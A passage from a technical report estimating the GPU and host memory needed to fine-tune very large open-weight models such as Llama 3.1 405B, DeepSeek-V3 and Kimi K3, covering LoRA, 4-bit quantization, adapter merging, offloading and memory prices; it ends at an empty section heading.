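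LoRA reduces the memory and data transfer RL needs in ways that don't apply to supervised fine-tuning. Some RL methods compare the new model with the original to keep it from drifting too far, which requires another copy of the model in full fine-tuning. With LoRA, Jiang notes, the software can recover the original by temporarily switching off the added matrices. LoRA also leaves much less data to send to the generator, because only the added matrices have to be sent. For comparison, LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes cutting the time to transfer all of Kimi K2's weights from 53 seconds to 7.2, using 32 GB of extra host memory for each training process.

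Patronus AI ran LoRA reinforcement learning on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 with 16 B200 GPUs across two nodes, using eight for training and eight for generation (*Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground*). The run used 4-bit weights. The task was to play the first level of a Mario game, with a reward for how far Mario got.

### Training Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the largest model in the fine-tuning runs documented here. LMSYS used LoRA with rank-32 matrices to train it to solve mathematics problems, on 64 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs (16 nodes with four each).

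The same 64 GPUs did both the training and the generation. The generator used up to 225 GiB of each GPU's 277 GiB (about 297 GB), and the trainer took about 155 GiB at startup, so the two had to take turns. While the trainer ran, the generator released its working memory but left its 4-bit weights in place. The trainer used 16-bit weights, which average 88 GB per GPU, and split the model into eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs each.

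The LoRA matrices for the experts could have become very large, so the engineers had all the experts in a layer share one of the two thin matrices, while each expert kept its own version of the other. Based on the model's published dimensions, this roughly halves how many numbers must be trained, to about 24 billion. After each step, the trainer sent only these matrices to the generator. It sent them in 278 chunks, which reduced peak memory by about 48 GiB per GPU.

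In each step, the model generated 64 answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and the trainer updated the matrices once. The run stopped at its 12-hour limit, after 60 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 13 correct answers (43.3%) to 23 (76.7%) and was still rising when the run ended.

Some of this improvement may have come from the model writing shorter solutions, because the test marked any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong. The test also had only thirty problems. Still, ten more correct answers is a large change for a run of this length, and good evidence that LoRA can change the behaviour of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

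The run used 768 GPU-hours, but very little of this was training arithmetic. The answers contained at most 16 million tokens in total. Training on that many tokens with LoRA would take about 5 GPU-hours at the speed Meta measured on H100s, less than 1% of the time used. The rest must have gone mainly to generation, testing, communication and waiting.

Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 is possible too. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, used RL to train the model as a coding agent, completing 50 steps within a day. They don't give the total number of GPUs, but they do show what used the memory.

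The 5.6 TB of 16-bit weights stayed in GPU memory, while the optimizer state went to host memory. With Adam's two averages stored at 16 bits, the data in host memory took 12 bytes per parameter, including 4 for a temporary copy of the gradients. Feng and Bertoncini nearly eliminated that copy by moving the gradients to host memory in small pieces and updating the weights one piece at a time. That leaves about 8 bytes per parameter, or 22 TB, which would fill the host memory of 12 servers like ScienceOne-AI's.

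They also found that, with about 100,000 tokens per GPU, the standard code for one operation in the experts stored more than 100 GB of activations on each GPU. Their replacement kept only the operation's input and recalculated the rest, which saved about 90 GB, or a third of a B300's memory. Together, the two changes cut the number of GPUs needed for each copy of the trainer by about 40%. The generator could run on a single B300 node at 4 bits, whereas a 16-bit version would have needed four nodes. Each full checkpoint was about 28 TB and would have taken 75 to 90 minutes to save at the original speed of 5 to 6 GB a second.

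### Used and needed

In this table, "full" means full fine-tuning.

| Model | Method | GPUs used | Total GPU memory | Smallest set-up reported | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | LoRA, supervised | 8 MI300X | 1.5 TB | 8 | Test of AMD GPUs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LoRA on 4-bit weights, supervised | 16 H100 | 1.3 TB | 16 | Medical reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3/R1 | LoRA, supervised | 24 H100 | 1.9 TB | 24, or fewer with offloading | Low-cost customisation |
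| Llama 3.1 405B (Hermes 3) | Full, supervised | 128 H100 | 10.2 TB | 56 with offloading | General assistant |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Hermes 4) | Full, supervised | 192 B200 | 35 TB | not given | Reasoning and general assistant |
| DeepSeek-V3/R1 | Full, supervised | 256 H100 with offloading | 20.5 TB | 128 with offloading | Reasoning |
| GLM-5.2 | LoRA on 4-bit weights, RL | 16 B200 | 2.9 TB | 16 | Playing a Mario level |
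| Kimi K3 | LoRA, RL | 64 GB300 | 19 TB | not given | Mathematics |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full, RL | 96 H20 with offloading | 9.2 TB | 96 with offloading | Mathematics |
| GLM-5 | Full, RL | 224 H200 | 32 TB | not given | Software engineering |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Tülu 3) | Full, supervised and RL | 256 | 20.5 TB | not given | General assistant |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Full, RL | not given | 23 TB at the minimum | 288 A100 | Estimate of requirements |

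The totals are based on an assumed 184 GB of memory for each B200 and 80 GB for each GPU used for Tülu 3. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) gives the 184 GB figure for the closely related GB200.

Hermes 3 offers the clearest comparison between the hardware used and the hardware needed. After several trials, its developers found that 56 H100s were the fewest that could train Llama 405B with standard FSDP on examples of 8,000 tokens. This required offloading, which they estimated made training 45% less efficient. Their actual run took 16 hours on 128 GPUs, and would have taken nearly three days on 56 at the lower efficiency. The developers used more than twice the minimum hardware to save about two days, but a determined actor might well accept the longer run to use fewer GPUs.

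Some of the other minimums are probably too high. ScienceOne-AI reported no trials with fewer than 16 servers, although more than half of the GPU memory was free at that size. By the standard count, everything needed for full fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 would fit in the host memory of six such servers, not counting buffers and other overhead. LMSYS's Kimi K3 run had to fit a generator as well as the trainer. The memory the trainer used at start-up would fit on about 36 GB300s if the software could divide it evenly, so supervised LoRA training might need little more than half of the 64 GPUs.

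The published examples are not representative. Organisations with large clusters have little reason to find out how few GPUs would do, while companies selling training software or computing time benefit from making the requirements look low. Felafax and HPC-AI showed that their training programs ran on very short examples but published no tests of the finished models, so their figures are better evidence of what fits in memory than of what produces a good model.

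Other developers don't disclose their hardware. Microsoft and the search company Perplexity each retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on topics it had avoided. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the aim as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship while preserving the model's reasoning ability. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports 110,000 training examples about safety and refusals and about 350,000 more about topics with reported biases, but not how many GPUs the company used.

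## How far does low-precision training lower the requirement?

Storing the fixed weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed for LoRA by almost three quarters, enough that even Kimi K3 could fit on a single node of the newest GPUs. It saves very little memory in full fine-tuning. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, training LoRA matrices on top of a 4-bit model. Until then, engineers had mostly used quantization to run finished models, and the usual methods failed during training.

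### How QLoRA works

QLoRA quantizes a 16-bit model in blocks of 64 weights. It divides each block by the largest absolute value in it, so that every value lies between −1 and 1, then replaces each value with the nearest of sixteen fixed levels. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so Dettmers and colleagues spaced the levels to give each about the same number of weights. This puts the levels closer together near zero, where most weights are.

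Here is the calculation for a block of only four weights:

```
original weights      0.020    -0.050    0.100    0.010
divided by 0.100      0.200    -0.500    1.000    0.100
nearest level         0.161    -0.525    1.000    0.080
multiplied by 0.100   0.0161   -0.0525   0.1000   0.0080
```

The software stores a 4-bit code for each level in the third row, plus the block's scale of 0.100. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Dettmers and colleagues also quantized the scales, which reduced this overhead to 0.127 bits per weight.

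The 4-bit codes are only for storage. When the calculation reaches a matrix, the software expands it to 16 bits (the last row above), multiplies the input by it and discards the expanded copy. These temporary copies need little space, since the largest matrices in Llama 3.1 405B take about 1.7 GB each at 16 bits. The backward pass expands each matrix again to pass the error back to earlier layers, but the software computes weight gradients only for the LoRA matrices, which stay at 16 bits. The 4-bit weights never change, so no small update is lost to rounding.

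For a 65-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory needed from more than 780 GB for ordinary fine-tuning to less than 48 GB, the capacity of one professional graphics card. LoRA accounts for most of that reduction, since the fixed weights would take only 130 GB at 16 bits. Storing those weights in a 4-bit format further reduced the hardware needed from two data-centre GPUs to one smaller card.

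Full fine-tuning can't use the same method, because it changes every weight by amounts far too small for a 4-bit format to record. The optimizer still needs its 32-bit copy of the weights and its two averages. Replacing only the 16-bit working weights with 4-bit ones would save about 1.5 of the 16 bytes per parameter, which would lower Kimi K3's total from 44.8 TB to about 41 TB.

QLoRA performed about as well as 16-bit LoRA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models of 7 to 65 billion parameters averaged 53.1% after QLoRA, 53.0% after 16-bit LoRA, and 52.2% after training with a simpler 4-bit format. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports similar results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 88.8% on school mathematics with QLoRA and 89.0% with 16-bit LoRA. QLoRA used about half the memory in that test. All of these models are much smaller than the largest open-weight models.

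### Fitting 405 and 671 billion parameters on one node

The exact size at 4 bits depends on how many weights share a scale:

| Format | Bits per weight, with scales | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA's format with compressed scales | 4.127 | 209 GB | 346 GB |
| MXFP4 (32 weights per 8-bit scale) | 4.25 | 215 GB | 356 GB |
| NVFP4 (16 weights per 8-bit scale) | 4.5 | 228 GB | 377 GB |

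In practice, 4-bit files often average more than four bits per weight, because engineers keep the more sensitive layers at higher precision. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested a 4-bit version of DeepSeek that averaged 4.82 bits per weight, or about 404 GB. A node of eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of memory, which still leaves more than 200 GB for the LoRA matrices and activations.

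Snowflake had already fitted Llama 405B on such a node with 8-bit weights. Full fine-tuning would have needed 1.4 TB per GPU with the gradients and optimizer state divided among the GPUs and a complete copy of the weights on each. LoRA brought this down to 825 GB, and storing the weights in 8 bits and splitting them across the GPUs reduced it to 60 GB.

Activations and other training data added roughly 14 GB, bringing the total to 74 GB on an 80 GB GPU. That left almost nothing for fragmentation and communication, so the engineers moved some of the weights to host memory, which made the run much slower. With 4-bit weights, each GPU's share would have been about 27 GB instead of 51 GB, and one node would probably have been enough without offloading.

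Snowflake's evidence on model quality is limited. Its engineers compared the training loss with and without each step on one dataset, a test that would reveal a serious fault but not a small decline in the finished model's quality.

### Models that arrive in 4 bits

Anyone who wanted a 4-bit version of Llama 405B had to make one or find one, and accept whatever the rounding had damaged. Since late 2025, several developers of very large models have released 4-bit weights themselves. Kimi K2 Thinking takes 594 GB, according to Willison, compared with 1.03 TB for the original Kimi K2. (His earlier figure of 959 GB for that model was evidently in binary gigabytes.)

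These releases are only partly 4-bit. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the series, has 4-bit experts but keeps its attention layers and shared experts at 16 bits, as AMD's *Hands-on Quantizing and Serving of Large Models* explains. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the same division, adopted from OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025. The experts hold most of the parameters, so compressing the rest would save little memory.

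Developers prepare such models with quantization-aware training, in which the software rounds the weights to 4 bits in every forward pass. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and no gradient would get through. The software therefore treats the slope as 1 and applies the update to a 16-bit copy of the weights. Because of this copy, the developer saves no memory during training, but people who later run the model or train LoRA matrices on it do.

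Quality is less of a concern with these models than with a home-made 4-bit copy. Moonshot AI reported all of Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark scores at 4 bits, so anyone who downloads it gets the model that Moonshot tested. Converting between 4-bit formats also seems to reduce quality very little. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* lists six benchmarks on which the converted model scored within two points of the original, and sometimes above it.

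Some evidence also comes from training models above 100 billion parameters. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and on Kimi K2 Thinking, in which the models generated answers at 16, 8 or 4 bits. Scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose along nearly the same curve in each case. The 4-bit version of Kimi K2 Thinking could generate answers on a single node of H200s (the "single H200" in the title), which was much faster than splitting the work across two nodes. But the trainer kept 16-bit weights, so only the generator needed less memory.

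*Orbit*, a training package from SphereLab at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, extends the saving to the trainer by leaving the weights at the precision in which the developer released them and training only small 16-bit matrices. Its documentation reports stable reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6 and on the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each on one node of eight B200s. According to an article by the technology outlet Machine Heart, Kimi's test accuracy rose steadily over about 200 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't improve, which the article attributes to training data from which an already strong model could learn little. The DeepSeek run is therefore good evidence that a model of that size fits in one node's memory during training, but weak evidence that this training can improve it.

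Neither project compared 4-bit and 16-bit LoRA on the same trillion-parameter model. The 16-bit run would need the hardware that 4-bit training is meant to avoid.

### Smaller weights, larger models

The sevenfold growth in parameters from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3 only doubled the size of the download. Nodes grew faster than that. This table gives the share of a node's GPU memory that the released weights would fill:

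| Model and release precision | 8 H100s (640 GB) | 8 H200s (1,128 GB) | 8 B300s (2,304 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 127% | 72% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 105% | 59% | 29% |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 161% | 91% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 4-bit experts | 93% | 53% | 26% |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit experts | 244% | 138% | 68% |

Someone with the newest node is better placed to modify Kimi K3 than the owner of an H100 node was to modify Llama in 2024. But an H100 node now falls further short of the requirement than it did then, and an H200 node, which could hold every earlier model in the table, can't hold K3.

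The cloud company Spheron calculates that an eight-GPU B200 node, with 1,536 GB of memory, is about 25 GB too small to hold even K3's weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, gives 16 B200s as the minimum and notes that the model "can barely fit" on one B300 node. Older GPUs still work in larger numbers. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s in four nodes.

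Supervised LoRA training of Kimi K3 should fit on eight B300s, an eighth of the number of GPUs in LMSYS's run. The B300 node would have about 740 GB left after loading the weights. The added matrices would take between 26 GB and 420 GB, depending on their rank, and short examples need little memory for activations. This estimate covers only memory and assumes software that can train directly on the 4-bit files.

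Moving from 16 to 4 bits offset most of the growth in parameter count up to K3, but developers can make that move only once. Another doubling in parameters at the same precision would produce a download of about 3.1 TB, too large for a B300 node. GLM-5.3 can still shrink because Z.ai released it at 16 bits. Phala's *Running GLM-5.2 1M Context on a Single 8×H200 Node* (2026) describes reducing GLM-5.2, the previous version, from 755 GB at 8 bits to 368 GB, mostly at 4 bits.

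### When a 4-bit model takes up more than 4 bits

Training software often undoes the memory saving. Some programs expand the whole model to 16 bits when they load it, as the trainer in LMSYS's K3 run did. K3's weights then take 5.6 TB, which would fill two B300 nodes and part of a third before training began. Fireworks AI, which sells fine-tuning, found the same problem with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. At 16 bits, the experts alone took up most of the memory on an eight-GPU node.

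Patronus AI ran into a less obvious version of this with GLM-5.2. Its engineers expected the 4-bit weights to take about 55 GB on each of eight B200s, but they took 110 GB because NVIDIA's software had stored every 4-bit matrix twice. The forward pass reads a matrix along its rows and the backward pass reads it along its columns, and the GPU's 4-bit circuits require values that share a scale to be neighbours in the direction of reading. In the first copy, each scale covers sixteen neighbours in a row, so sixteen neighbours in a column all have separate scales. The software therefore kept a second copy with its own scales for the backward pass.

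The engineers deleted the second copy and had the backward pass expand the first to 16 bits each time. This reduced the weights to 56 GB per GPU but added calculation to every step. Duplicating K3's experts would increase its weights to about 3 TB, too large for a B300 node. Patronus also had to write its own support for combining this 4-bit format with LoRA, so the saving depended on engineers who could find and fix such problems.

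Patronus compared 4-bit and 16-bit weights on a cut-down, five-layer version of GLM to check whether the lower precision harmed learning. The training curves mostly overlapped. The full 744-billion-parameter model also learned its examples, but Patronus had no 16-bit run of that size to compare it with.

### Merging the changes back

Developers often merge the LoRA matrices into the model by calculating W + BA once and saving the result, which makes the model simpler to distribute and slightly faster to run. With 4-bit weights, however, merging can erase the effects of the LoRA training.

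The cause is the wide spacing of 4-bit numbers. According to *QuantForge* (2026), MXFP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, apart from signs and scales. The values nearest to 4 are 3 and 6, so a weight stored as 4 rounds back to 4 unless the update lowers it past 3.5 or raises it past 5. A weight therefore has to move by at least 12.5% before its stored value changes, whereas at 16 bits 0.2–0.4% is enough.

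Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, used LoRA to make small corrections to how NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 acts in long coding tasks. They then measured how much of the update was lost when the LoRA matrices were merged into the model's weights. Merging them into the 16-bit release removed 66% of the update, measured by its overall size. Merging them into NVIDIA's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release removed 93%, and none of the adapted 4-bit weights changed. Rounding also distorts what survives, because it keeps the updates that are large compared with their weight, whether or not they matter most for the behaviour.

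Sandha and colleagues wanted the smallest update that would work, so their losses are near the upper end. Even in their run, the share of the update that survived merging at 16 bits rose from 7% after five steps to 34% after a hundred as the update grew. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports mixed results. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to sort banking questions with 93% accuracy, but a simple merge into NVFP4 cut its accuracy to 56%, not far above the 49% it started with. Two MoE models with more than 100 billion parameters, in MXFP4, lost only a little accuracy.

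Developers can avoid the problem by rounding the merged weights at every training step, so that the model learns through the changes that survive rounding. Sandha and colleagues used this method to raise the 16-bit Nemotron's score on a test of command-line tasks from 60.7% to 69.1%, and the quantized release improved as well. An easier solution is to keep the matrices separate instead of merging them. In *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with QLoRA got 65% of test requests exactly right with separate matrices and 0% after a 4-bit merge. The score with separate matrices was close to the score after 16-bit fine-tuning. LMSYS also kept the matrices separate for Kimi K3, and the small difference between the 16-bit trainer and the 4-bit generator stayed constant throughout the run.

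Separate matrices are hardly an inconvenience for someone who wants to use a modified model privately. The merging problem mainly affects people who want to publish one self-contained 4-bit model.

### Below 4 bits

Smaller formats would reduce the hardware further, but accuracy becomes harder to preserve. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. These are the declines in the average score, relative to the 8-bit original:

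| Version | Average bits per weight | Size | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.82 | 404 GB | 0.7% | none | 1.4% |
| Standard 3-bit | 3.81 | 320 GB | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Selective 3-bit | 3.59 | 301 GB | 0.3% | none | 0.3% |
| Standard 2-bit | 2.91 | 244 GB | not tested | 8.9% | 14.7% |
| Selective 2-bit | 2.70 | 226 GB | 0.9% | not tested | not tested |

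Differences of about a point are within the noise of some of these tests, so 3 and 4 bits are hard to tell apart. The standard 2-bit version is clearly worse, and reduced the updated V3's score on AIME from 58% to 31%. The selective versions give more bits to the layers that rounding harms most, and the 2-bit one did surprisingly well. But Zhao and colleagues tested it only on R1, so its advantage may be partly due to the model.

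These experiments measured how well the compressed models run, not how well they can be fine-tuned. Training could recover some of the lost accuracy, since Dettmers and colleagues found that fine-tuning after 4-bit quantization fully recovered the accuracy of 16-bit LoRA on models of up to 65 billion parameters. Training could also make the loss larger, because the LoRA matrices would be trained on top of a model that already makes more mistakes.

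At 2.5 bits per weight, the level that *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* aims for, Kimi K3 would take about 875 GB and fit on a node of H200s again. DeepSeek's results may not predict how well this would work, because Zhao and colleagues started from 8-bit weights. The weights in K3's experts start at only 4 bits, and Moonshot trained the model to tolerate the rounding errors of that one format.

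## Can it be done on a machine that one person owns?

One person with one machine can train LoRA matrices for DeepSeek-V3. Engineers have done it with two GPUs, at about 40 tokens a second. But the machine also needed a server processor and more than a terabyte of host memory. That memory alone would cost about $60,000 at September 2026 prices. Full fine-tuning on a single GPU has been done for models of up to about 120 billion parameters, less than a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

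### Why the experts can stay in host memory

A home computer's GPU typically has 24 to 32 GB of memory, which it reads at about 1,000 GB a second. Its connection to host memory carries only 32 GB a second, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *DALI*. Offloading programs designed for dense models copy every weight across this connection on each pass. For Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, one pass takes at least 25 seconds, and generating each token requires a new pass.

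MoE models allow a better arrangement, in which the parameters that every token uses stay on the GPU. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer and uses eight of them for each token, according to *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026). The model's dimensions imply that the routed experts hold about 654 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Every token uses the remaining 17 billion, which include the attention layers. These take about 34 GB at 16 bits, so they can stay on one or two GPUs.

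The experts stay in host memory, where the CPU does their calculations. Only a token's intermediate results have to cross the slow connection between the CPU and the GPU, about 14 KB per layer in each direction. Copying a single expert to the GPU would mean moving 88 MB.

This works best when the model handles a few tokens at a time. A training batch has thousands, which means far more arithmetic for the CPU. Zhu and colleagues point out that when many tokens go to the same expert, copying that expert to the GPU is faster than doing its calculations on the CPU. Their program chooses between the two for each expert as it runs. It processed prompts 3.8 times as fast and generated text about twice as fast as KTransformers, a well-known program that assigns whole layers to one processor or the other.

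A dense model gains much less from sharing the work with a CPU, because it has no rarely used parameters to leave there. Every token uses all 405 billion of Llama's parameters, about 20 times as many as it would use in DeepSeek-V3's routed experts. At the speed KVCache-AI measured on a server CPU, the arithmetic alone would limit LoRA training to about 8 tokens a second for Llama and about 165 for DeepSeek-V3's experts.

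### DeepSeek-V3 on two graphics cards

KVCache-AI, which develops KTransformers, combined it with the fine-tuning program LLaMA-Factory to train LoRA matrices. The GPUs compute attention and send each layer's results to the CPU, which runs the experts in the forward and backward passes. For DeepSeek-V3, this took about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2–1.3 TB of host memory. The host memory figure is roughly the size of the experts at 16 bits.

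KVCache-AI describes the hardware as two to four RTX 4090s, a gaming card that normally has 24 GB. Two standard cards hold 48 GB, which is too little, and three would leave only 2 GB to spare. The evaluation used two 48 GB versions of the card and an Intel Xeon server processor with special circuits for matrix arithmetic.

Each update processed 16 examples of 512 tokens and took 203 seconds, so the million-token job would take about 6.9 hours. The CPU performed about 18 trillion operations a second in the experts, less than a twentieth of what an H100 achieves in training. KVCache-AI's formula implies that this arithmetic took only about 50 of the 203 seconds. Most of the rest presumably went to attention, moving data and waiting. Better software might reduce that time.

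The training raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 58% to 79% on multiple-choice questions from AfriMed-QA, a set of African medical questions. It also moved the model's translations much closer to a requested style. KVCache-AI reasonably calls these results "existence evidence" that the system works, because most of its tests used a single dataset with no more than 20,000 examples. The tests don't show how well the method would do with more data or repeated runs, but they may be enough for someone who wants one narrow change.

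Only the graphics cards in KVCache-AI's machine are consumer hardware. Zhu and colleagues describe a typical local PC as having 32–128 GB of host memory and costing $2,000–5,000. KVCache-AI's machine had about ten times the top of that memory range, and that much memory requires a server motherboard as well as a server processor. One person can own such a computer, but few people would already have one at home.

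A later release of KVCache-AI's software extended support for processors without the special matrix circuits, but the expert routines it added for fine-tuning use those circuits.

### Training every parameter from host memory

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses host memory for full fine-tuning. It keeps the weights, gradients and Adam's averages (the optimizer state) there and copies the weights to the GPU one layer at a time. While the GPU calculates with one layer, the program copies the next one in and moves finished gradients out. Without this overlap, training ran 31% slower. The CPU updates the weights because sending the optimizer state to the GPU and back would take longer than calculating the update.

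The GPU's memory then needs to hold only the current layers and the activations, and host memory limits model size. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters with one H200 and 1.5 TB of host memory. They count 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.44 TB for the largest model, so the host memory was almost full. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same maximum on the same hardware.

A cheaper GPU doesn't necessarily lower the limit on model size. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) reports fine-tuning models of more than 123 billion parameters on one RTX 4090. Yuan and colleagues also tested an older gaming card, the RTX 3090, in a workstation with 251 GB of host memory. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on it at 341 tokens a second, or a million tokens in 49 minutes. By the 12-byte count, the next model in the series,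 with 32 billion parameters, would have needed 384 GB of host memory.

The count of 12 bytes is low because it leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights that preserves small updates. *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes that copy in its comparison of several offloading programs on a server with four H100s and about 2 TB of host memory. MegaTrain, two other programs, and KTransformers in its full fine-tuning mode all ran out of host memory on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues' own program trained the model at up to 10,900 tokens a second, using 1.7 TB.

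Yang and colleagues' program was 26 to 60 times as fast as KTransformers at most batch sizes on a smaller Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Both ran on the same four H100s, but KTransformers ran the experts on the CPU, and that work took 70% of the time in a typical update. Yang and colleagues' program instead copied the experts to the GPUs and used each copy for many tokens. It also trained the same model on four consumer RTX 4090s, at up to 11,600 tokens a second.

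These comparisons involved full fine-tuning of much smaller models, but they suggest that a private machine could exceed 40 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3. Yuan and colleagues measured about 26 GB a second between host memory and a GPU. At that speed, copying all of DeepSeek-V3's 16-bit experts to the GPU would take about 50 seconds, whether the batch had 8,000 tokens or 80,000. Larger batches would therefore increase the number of tokens processed per second, until the GPU's own speed became the limit.

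Copying layers to the GPU would also suit a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which takes about 209 GB at 4 bits and would fit in the host memory of the RTX 3090 workstation. The card sustained about 35 trillion operations a second, enough to train LoRA matrices for Llama at 14 tokens a second, or a million tokens in 19 hours. MegaTrain doesn't combine LoRA with 4-bit weights, so this speed is an estimate of what the hardware could do with suitable software.

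Full fine-tuning of the largest models is much less feasible on one machine. Even at 12 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would need 8.1 TB of host memory and Kimi K3 would need 33.6 TB. An H200 server usually has 2–4 TB, according to Yuan and colleagues.

### The price of a terabyte

These methods replace GPU memory with host memory because host memory has long been much cheaper, but the difference has narrowed sharply. In September 2026, Burke, Williams and Thang of the hardware outlet GamersNexus found that the price of 512 GB of server memory had risen from $4,200 to $23,811, or about $47 per gigabyte (*Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*). Only months earlier, Yuan and colleagues put host memory at $5–12 per gigabyte and the memory on an H200 at about $20. The comparison is imperfect because their figures are rough component costs and the GamersNexus figure is a reseller's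 retail price, but host memory is clearly no longer a cheap substitute.

This table applies GamersNexus's two prices to the jobs above. An asterisk marks a memory requirement calculated from the model's size.

| Job | Host memory | Cost at the earlier price | Cost in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit weights | 0.35 TB* | $2,900 | $16,000 |
| LoRA on DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit experts | 1.3 TB | $10,700 | $60,000 |
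| LoRA on Kimi K3, 4-bit experts | 1.56 TB* | $12,800 | $73,000 |
| Full fine-tuning, 120 billion parameters | 1.5 TB | $12,300 | $70,000 |
| Full fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 405B | 4.9 TB* | $40,000 | $228,000 |
| Full fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1 TB* | $66,000 | $377,000 |
| Full fine-tuning, Kimi K3 | 33.6 TB* | $276,000 | $1.6 million |

The rise comes mainly from AI data centres, which are buying much of the world's memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate for DRAM, the type of chip used for host memory. Manufacturers' DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier by this estimate, while shipments grew by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. Ordinary PC memory has become expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* puts 128 GB at $3,399, which is more than the price of a complete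 PC at the cheaper end of Zhu and colleagues' range.

Memory prices are now rising more slowly but show little sign of falling. In July, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that server memory prices were expected to rise by more than 30% in the third quarter. *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (Evertiq, 2026) gives a forecast of a 10–15% rise for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter. Supply may tighten further. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. Burke and colleagues also describe manufacturers committing half or more of their output to their largest customers for three to five years.

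Used parts may be cheaper, but prices vary widely. On the download page of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one user proposed running the model from 1.5 TB of older DDR4 server memory and budgeted $6,230–9,150 for the whole machine. Others replied that nobody could buy the parts at that price. One put 1.5 TB of the newer DDR5 memory at about $50,000, and at the price another gave for used DDR4, the memory alone would cost more than $20,000. A third reported buying small DDR4 modules in China for much less. The proposed machine hadn't been built, and its predicted speed of 3 to 6 tokens a second was based on 50 billion active parameters. The model actually has 104 billion, so the machine would run at about half that speed.

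Another way to save memory would be to delete the experts a model rarely uses. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two much smaller MoE models. Although a few experts handled a large share of the tokens, deleting the least useful 25% of experts lowered performance by more than 10%. Storing all the experts in 4 bits saves more memory and lowers performance far less.

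### Computers with unified memory

Some desktop computers avoid the slow connection. In Apple's Mac Studio, the CPU and GPU share one pool of unified memory, so the GPU can use up to 512 GB. Willison (2025) reports in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's machine-learning software, ran the trillion-parameter model on two such machines in its original 4-bit precision. It generated about 3,500 tokens at 15 tokens a second.

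That test involved running the model, not training it. To write a token, the computers read only the active experts and keep a small record of the earlier text. Training adds a backward pass, activations for every layer, and far more arithmetic for each batch. Training could be faster or slower than 15 tokens a second, because it handles many tokens at once but does more work on each.

The two machines might have enough memory for training. The converted model took 658 GB, which leaves more than 350 GB for LoRA matrices and activations. It is less clear whether the software can run the backward pass through 4-bit experts on Apple's GPUs fast enough for training to be practical.

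Yuan and colleagues' results on NVIDIA's GH200 offer indirect evidence. This data-centre chip has separate memory for its CPU and GPU, but the link between them is about seven times as fast as the one in an ordinary H200 server. Using a GH200 with 480 GB of host memory, they fully trained an experimental model of 43 billion parameters. A fast connection clearly helps with training, but the GH200 also does arithmetic much faster than a desktop computer, and 43 billion parameters is far fewer than a trillion. Burke and colleagues report that Apple has also raised the Mac Studio's price during the memory shortage.

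### Streaming from disk

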